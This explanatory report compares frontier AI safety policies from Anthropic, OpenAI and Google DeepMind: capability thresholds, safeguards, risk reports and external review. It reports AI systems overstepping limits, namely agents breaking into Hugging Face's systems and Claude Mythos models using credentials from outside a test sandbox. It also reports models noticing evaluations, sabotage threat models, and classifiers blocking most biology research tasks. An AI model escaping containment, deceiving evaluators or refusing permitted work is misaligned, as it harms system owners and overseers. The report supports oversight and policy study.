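# Frontier AI safety policies: capability thresholds, safety roadmaps, risk reports and external review

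## What frontier safety policies are and how two approaches emerged

A frontier safety policy, also called a safety framework, is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

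Under the early policies, a company specifies in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous without extra protection. If a model reaches them, the company adds the protection, and if the protection falls short, it stops scaling up and releasing models. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that this makes capability a stand-in for risk, because the company presumes that an unprotected model past a certain level of ability is unacceptably dangerous.

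Frontier safety policies use "catastrophic" in a narrow sense. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, it refers to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with other misuse through its ordinary usage rules. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk worth tracking should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in the same update.

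OpenAI and Anthropic both cover chemical and biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research itself. OpenAI also tracks cybersecurity, which none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy covers. Anthropic has a separate category for misaligned systems, meaning AI that might sabotage the organisation relying on it. OpenAI lists its nearest equivalents, such as models that underperform on purpose or undermine safeguards, as research topics that do not yet meet its tests. Anthropic's lack of a cybersecurity threshold looks odder after the summer of 2026, when the company disclosed evidence that its models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

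OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their policies before any law required them. OpenAI's stated reason, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was that its systems needed more care as they got closer to artificial general intelligence. Anthropic wanted to give other companies a model to copy. It also saw a public promise as a "forcing function" that would push its staff to do safety work that cuts across commercial priorities and would otherwise slip. Lawmakers later borrowed from these documents, and Williams and Freund trace parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act to them. But companies can rewrite policies they wrote themselves, and Anthropic has done so repeatedly.

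### The parts of a policy

A threat model describes how an AI system could lead to harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company developing the system must act, and safeguards are the measures it uses to prevent the harm. A risk threshold instead limits the harm itself, by setting how likely and how severe a harm the company will tolerate. Capabilities are much easier to measure than the probability of harm, which helps explain why the companies built their policies mainly on capability thresholds.

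A threat model is a specific account of who or what could cause harm with an AI model, and by what steps. One of Anthropic's threat models involves people with an undergraduate science education who get enough help from a model to make and use a biological weapon. The matching capability threshold is the level of model ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a new decision. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, screening conversations for misuse with programs called classifiers, monitoring, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy).

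Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, which now protects against chemical and biological misuse. In the first RSP, an ASL could describe a model as well as the protections around it, but since October 2024 the term has meant only the protections. Since 2026 Anthropic has used it only for protections already in place, because it decided that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid.

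Developers present the evidence in several kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes that model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in 2026 and promises to publish one every three to six months. Each report assesses the risk that remains after safeguards from all the models it covers, including some that only staff can use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

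Risk Reports also depend on a distinction between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is all the risk that a developer's models pose. Marginal risk is the risk they add to what other developers' models already pose. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, a new one can have high absolute risk but low marginal risk, so a company that argues from marginal risk can justify releasing a model it considers dangerous.

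External review is the assessment of a developer's models, reports or conduct by people outside the company. An embedded evaluator goes further by working inside the company, with continuing access to its models and staff. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees help oversee the company and have no financial stake in it. Since April 2026, the LTBT has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the LTBT's approval for its choice of reviewers.

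### From the first policy to the rewrites

Anthropic's first RSP took effect on 19 September 2023. It paired capability levels with the protections each would need, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document".

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, at a government summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to write such policies, with thresholds beyond which risk would be unacceptable unless they reduced it. They had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish them. Pistillo adds that 17 Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments in looser terms.

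The policies proved difficult to apply. When Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024, it also published a list of its own lapses, which remains on the policy's update page with the full version history (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy specified. Anthropic judged the consequences minimal. It also loosened several of the rules it had broken, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replacing prespecified tests with a general duty to show that a model was still well short of the threshold.

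The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, simplified its scale to two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its latest model did not cross its threshold for AI that could do the work of a junior researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. On 24 February it replaced its whole safety policy with version 3.0.

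Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. As a second reason, Williams and Freund report that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive *not* to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger enormous costs. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the implied promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, expected some readers to be upset at the retreat from "binding ourselves to the mast" and pointed out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy.

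On 18 August 2026, OpenAI also moved to change its Preparedness Framework. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and it had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported that OpenAI was "rewriting" the framework. OpenAI described the change more mildly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying it would "evolve" the framework using an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one.

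The High level in OpenAI's framework governs release, but the Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases and a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework.

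### Threshold-based and roadmap-based policies

Two approaches emerged from this history. One is the threshold-based policy, which allows further development or release at named capability levels only if specified safeguards are in place. Its clearest statement is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, which the company described as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. OpenAI's High and Critical levels work the same way.

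A roadmap-based policy sets public safety goals and reports progress on them, mostly without making development depend on meeting them. The leading example is version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable, and "not hard commitments". In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The target date was 1 January 2027, but the goal did not bar Anthropic from training or releasing a model if it missed that date. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026.

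Real policies mix these two approaches. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy still has a table of capability thresholds, and three of its four revisions between April and July 2026 changed the wording of one. The thresholds also still have consequences. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the public Risk Report omits important information, the company must obtain an external review. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

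Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared that threshold met. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Under OpenAI's policy, staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections work, and OpenAI publishes findings with each frontier release. The threshold-based policies were always conditional. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and meets other conditions. Anthropic's second version had a similar clause in a footnote. Both companies have also moved some of their legal compliance into separate documents. OpenAI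 (2026), for instance, published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, while calling the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

A reader therefore learns fairly little from the label. The more useful questions are what each approach obliges a company to do and who can check that it did.

A threshold-based policy is formally stricter because it can stop a release, but the company decides whether the threshold has been crossed and whether the safeguards are enough. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the decision. The wording is also often open to interpretation. Pistillo cites critics who noted that reasonable people could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon meant in OpenAI's first framework.

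A roadmap requires less of a company, and outsiders can follow parts of it more easily because they can compare a goal and its date with what the company later reports. The evidence behind the report is harder for them to check. Anthropic was to judge the jailbreak goal through a report comparing its own findings with those of the bug bounty. Williams and Freund worry that a company in this position is "grading its own homework".

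Outside reviewers can narrow that gap, within limits the company helps to set. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose when it did so. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had redacted a lot from METR's work, making it harder for others to check. He added that the review was separate from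 the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit.

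## Setting capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

To set a capability threshold, a company starts with a threat model and decides how much risk of the resulting harm it will tolerate. It then works out how capable a model would have to be to push the risk past that limit, and names the safeguards that would bring it back down. Published policies mostly describe the last steps of this process. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say which capabilities worry them and which safeguards follow, but none of them attaches a probability to its thresholds.

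### The procedure with numbers

To see how the steps fit together, suppose twenty people a year try to carry out an attack that would kill thousands. Each has a 0.1% chance of success unaided and a 2% chance with help from a new AI model. If the attempts are independent, the yearly chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that all twenty fail.

- With no model, it is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%.
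- If the model helps all twenty, it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.
- If safeguards deny help to 19 of the twenty, it is 1 − (0.999¹⁹ × 0.98), or about 3.8%.

If the company's limit is 5% a year, it can release the model with these safeguards but not without any. The company can also work backwards from its limit to set the capability threshold. A 5% yearly chance spread over twenty attackers is about 0.26% each, so any model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to more than 0.26% needs safeguards. The company still has to translate that figure into a specific ability, such as guiding a novice through a step where novices usually fail, and find a test for it.

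A little over half of the remaining 3.8% would exist without any AI, and the protected model accounts for the rest. If a rival already offered an equally capable model with no safeguards, the yearly chance would be 33% whatever this company did, so the marginal risk from its own model would be close to zero.

The company meets its limit only narrowly. Changing one assumption at a time is enough to break it:

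| Change to the protected case | Yearly chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.8% |
| Two attackers get help instead of one | 5.7% |
| Forty people try, and two get help | 7.5% |
| Help raises the chance of success to 5% instead of 2% | 6.8% |
| There is a 5% chance that someone publishes a jailbreak that works for all twenty | 5.3% |

Most of these inputs are hard to measure well. Would-be attackers hide, and successful attacks on this scale are too rare to give a reliable success rate. Researchers can't stage a real attack to see how much a model helps, so they run uplift studies, which compare how people do with and without the model on safer tasks that resemble parts of an attack. The input the company knows best is the strength of its safeguards, because it can pay testers to try to break them, but real attackers may be more patient or more skilled than the testers.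 Experiments can't settle whether 5% is the right figure, because it is a judgement about how much danger people should have to accept.

### Why the thresholds describe capabilities

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they limit harm directly. For example, a company might require that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. But risk is so hard to estimate that they recommend companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable, and they think regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

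This lets the company do the uncertain calculations before a release is at stake. Close to a launch date, its staff can then check a model against a description instead of arguing about probabilities. But the description is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. If the company keeps that estimate private, outsiders cannot tell whether it set the threshold at the equivalent of 0.26% or 2%.

Schuett also led a survey on the subject, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), with researchers from Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The team invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Academia, government,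 business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and roughly a quarter of the respondents.

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They disagreed most with the idea that AI companies should set thresholds alone (−1.43). This arrangement is close to current practice, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic consult outsiders but write their own thresholds. Respondents did not want governments to set them alone either (−0.42).

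In the survey, respondents outside the private sector leaned towards the recommendation to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.70), while those inside it were roughly neutral (−0.08). Only about 25 respondents worked in the private sector, and not necessarily for AI developers, so the result is weak evidence of what the companies that write these policies think. Experts also differed sharply on whether capability thresholds should decide if development pauses. About a third had no view either way on whether thresholds should be numerical.

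Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation with 45 participants alongside the survey. Thirteen participants mentioned risk thresholds, but some doubted that these would work in practice, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." The survey did not ask whether thresholds were the right tool, and its designers admit that the questions may have implied that they were.

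The term "capability threshold" has two meanings. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve developers' policies, uses it for a level of ability alone. The survey instead included adequate safeguards in the definition, and used "red line" for an ability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. None of the thresholds below is a red line in that sense, because each company leaves itself a way to proceed.

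### How the three companies word their thresholds

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model counts as High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent".

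Google DeepMind comes closest to the procedure above. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause that harm. Version 3.1 appeared on 17 April and was still the latest version Google DeepMind listed in late July. It added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but less than severe.

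Anthropic has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI and one for automated research.

#### Chemical and biological weapons

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a pathogen in the top danger class of the CDC, the US public health agency. It also reaches this threshold if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

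Anthropic similarly distinguishes between non-novel and novel weapons. A model meets the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold for novel weapons covers those that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. A model meets it if a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

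Google DeepMind has one Critical level here, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. It applies to a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so increases expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Google DeepMind's staff therefore have to estimate risk to know whether a model has crossed this capability threshold, which gives no figure for that risk.

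The baseline matters as much as the ability, because it sets the unaided chance of success (0.1% in the worked example). OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Keeping the baseline in the past stops a company from comparing each model with the previous one and finding only a small step every time.

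#### Cyberattacks and manipulation

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rates High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model rates Critical if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

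Google DeepMind's version is shorter. Its only test is whether a model helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale. The company also has a level for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, again with expected harm at severe scale. OpenAI, which dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, has no equivalent.

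#### AI research

The thresholds for AI research are the most quantitative. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would accept either of two signs of this: an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

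Anthropic has reworded its research threshold, which can also be met in either of two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes.

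Google DeepMind's lower capability level for AI research applies once people have used a model to accelerate AI progress "substantially" from historical rates. The higher level applies when a model can fully automate, at roughly the same cost, the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities.

A tripling in the speed of AI progress would pass Anthropic's doubling test if automation plausibly explained it, but would fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold test. Whether it reached Google DeepMind's lower level would depend on the meaning of "substantially". Pistillo cites a British government recommendation that different observers with the same information agree on whether a model has met a threshold. A numerical threshold makes agreement easier, although people can still disagree about how to measure the speed of progress. "Uplift in reference scenarios" is harder to apply consistently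 unless the observers can see the scenarios.

#### Misaligned models

A model meets Anthropic's misalignment threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is skilled enough at pursuing goals and at subterfuge that catastrophic sabotage is plausible. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

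Google DeepMind handles this with a Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" a significant loss of human control. Both companies therefore act on the possibility that a model would misbehave, without waiting for proof, which makes these thresholds easier to reach than the ones for weapons or research.

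OpenAI covers misalignment under cybersecurity. In April 2025, it warned that a High model able to act for long periods without direction might bypass its sandboxing (isolation from other systems) and monitoring, and so undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. A threshold cannot trigger safeguards in time if the company underestimates the model's capabilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model that later broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

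### What crossing a threshold triggers

The table shows the main consequences in each policy.

| Threshold | Before release or internal use | During development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Misuse safeguards before outside release (biology and cyber); misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use (cyber only) | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |
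| Google DeepMind, Critical levels for misuse | A safety case and an acceptable remaining risk before outside release | Security that the company judges adequate |
| Google DeepMind, Critical levels for research | The same, and also before high-risk internal use | Security that the company judges adequate |
| Anthropic, company plans | ASL-3 or equally strong protections (weapons); disclosure in Risk Reports (misalignment); security, logging, alignment and red-teaming work (research) | A delay for automated research, if no competitor is close behind |

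Version 2 of OpenAI's framework specified no safeguards for the Critical level, which has the most drastic consequence. In all three categories, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified what a Critical standard required. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticizes the High safeguards. It points out that the sections on safeguards mostly give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". In the terms of the worked example, OpenAI promised to block attackers without saying whether it would block 19 out of 20 or 15 out of 20.

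In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

Some of OpenAI's newer safeguards do not depend on the High and Critical levels. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for every model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web reported that the monitoring checks every token (a small unit of text that a model produces) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. "At least as capable as Sol" is also a capability threshold, but much easier to apply than a description of a cyberattack, because staff only have to compare two models.

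On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for them. By November, the company also held that frontier training should take place without live internet access. These measures protect against a model whose abilities the company has misjudged, something the High and Critical levels cannot do by themselves.

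Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each Critical level, using a scale that the research organisation RAND developed for protecting model weights. For all three misuse levels, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's Level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. It recommends Level 3 for the lower research level and Level 4 for the higher one, but says that Level 4 only works if the whole field adopts it.

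It decides what risk to tolerate by weighing benefits against harms. It accepts that governments might want to steal a model with strong cyber abilities, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. It concludes that the benefits of higher security probably don't justify the harm to innovation. It publishes no figures for this comparison, so an outsider who values security and innovation differently has no calculation to check.

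Google DeepMind can also depart from its recommendations. It may accept weaker security than it recommends if other developers use the same level for similar models. When it judges the remaining misuse risk, it may consider that other public models are just as capable and less well protected. This marginal-risk argument compares a model with those already available, whereas the company's misuse thresholds are defined against a world without generative AI. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall, but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

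### Anthropic's two columns

For each threshold, Anthropic gives both its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following unilaterally. The recommendations mostly call for a "strong argument" that a given harm will not become significantly more likely, and developers can choose the safeguards that would support that argument.

For non-novel weapons, Anthropic's own plans nearly match what it recommends for developers. It plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, and continual searches for jailbreaks. Anthropic recommends that developers show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous by using a model or stealing its weights. It expects its protections to meet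 this standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

Anthropic's recommendation and its own plan differ more for novel weapons than for non-novel ones. It recommends protection that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat, which it thinks would probably require security close to RAND's Level 4. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to share the most worrying threat pathways with policymakers. Anthropic does not state that it expects to meet its own recommendation for novel weapons, as it does for non-novel weapons.

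Anthropic's plan for misaligned models is mainly to describe their abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It expects to meet the matching recommendation, which calls for a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. At first, that argument can rest on what the models are unable to do. As models improve, developers would need evidence from monitoring, restrictions and tests of the models' behaviour.

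Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go furthest beyond its own plans on automated research, the threshold it declared met in November. The company plans ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive logs of its critical AI development activities, and systematic tests of Claude's alignment. It recommends that developers be able to argue that neither state-backed users nor insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause catastrophe. Developers should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence in their safety analysis, since those systems may have produced much of it.

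Anthropic's policy is unusually frank because its two columns show where the company's plans fall short of what it believes safety requires. They also mean that the company can cross a threshold without a firm duty to implement every safeguard on a long list of recommendations.

### A proposal for shared limits

In late November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different way to set thresholds, through common standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit. The standards would also cap how far AI could exceed human abilities, and developers could adjust the caps as safety techniques improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal left open how the limits would be enforced and what role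 governments might play.

OpenAI wanted to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and on other evaluations. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reported logarithmic values that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave for the company's models. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematical problems, and Pachocki expected another set of transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

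A perplexity limit skips most of the procedure described at the start of this section. It uses a measure of general ability and a condition for going further, without specifying an attacker or estimating harm. This makes it useful for dangers nobody has thought of yet, which threat models miss by definition. But perplexity is a poor guide to which dangers a model poses. Pachocki acknowledged that it does not map directly onto particular tasks, and that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity.

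His proposal also fails the test that the experts in the 2024 survey ranked highest, which is whether outsiders can verify a threshold. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI calculated its scores from private internal code, and InfoCom reported that third parties cannot check them.

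## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company's staff draw out as much of the model's ability as they can and compare the results with the threshold's wording. They also allow for errors in the tests and for gains the model may make over the next few months. Then someone has to decide and record the reasons. Tests can settle the question when a model is far from a threshold, but close to one the answer depends much more on judgement and on what the company does when it isn't sure.

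### From test to decision

The first step is what researchers call elicitation, which means trying to draw out the best performance a model can give. A model that fails a task once may succeed with better instructions, software tools or more attempts. Suppose it gets a difficult step right 5% of the time, and an attacker can tell a working answer from a useless one. Over twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one working answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A tester who reports only the 5% rate has badly underestimated the attacker's chance of success.

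Anthropic admitted that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked elicitation techniques such as best-of-N sampling, which keeps the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. Its first policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. Under its second policy, testers instead had to match the effort they would expect from real adversaries. This is a better target, but testers have to guess how hard an adversary would try.

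Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Compared with other recent Claude models, however, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated, so some of the improvement might come from noticing the test. Anthropic accepts that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Besides such tests, it draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and research into the model's inner workings.

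Even a well-run test rarely measures exactly what a threshold describes. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons applies to a model that can stand in for a world-leading specialist. To see how close Mythos 5.2 came, Anthropic had teams use it on demanding research tasks, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

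Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. The blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but called assessments like this "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The estimate of working days nearly doubled from one model to the next, and outsiders cannot tell whether another doubling would cross the threshold.

Staff must then allow for what the model could do soon after the test, because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model and its successor may already be in training. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. That buffer lasts about ten months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and about five months if it grows 81-fold. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because its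 tests could not support such precise predictions, and asked staff for informal estimates of future gains instead.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve the report only when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* names Sam McCandlish as the current officer, so both people who make the final decision are co-founders of the company.

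If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses research or misalignment risks well beyond those the company has already analysed in public, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so deciding slowly gives it more time to publish.

### Crossed, or not ruled out

In the earlier worked example, a model needed safeguards once it raised an attacker's chance of success above 0.26%. Suppose a study estimates that chance at 0.20%, with a plausible range from 0.12% to 0.35%. Because the range includes 0.26%, the study neither shows that the model crosses the threshold nor rules it out. A company that has to rule out a crossing would add the safeguards, while one that waits for proof would release the model without them.

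Anthropic has used both standards. From October 2024, its staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so doubt counted in favour of stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the automated research threshold is met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds, so doubt leaves the threshold uncrossed. The misalignment threshold takes a more cautious approach by requiring only that sabotage be plausible.

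Precaution can restrict legitimate work. According to Help Net Security, the classifiers on Fable 5.2, the broadly available version of Mythos 5.2, block most biology research tasks. Researchers can apply for access to Mythos, but they have to go through vetting, which might be unnecessary if the finding behind the restrictions was overcautious. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acted before they had proof because missing a real danger could be far worse.

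#### ASL-3, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had activated those protections. It had decided that it could no longer rule out, as clearly as it had for earlier models, that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons, though it had not established that the model did. In one trial, people using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as a control group at drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed under the weaker ASL-2 protections.

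Eight days earlier, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on every request than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

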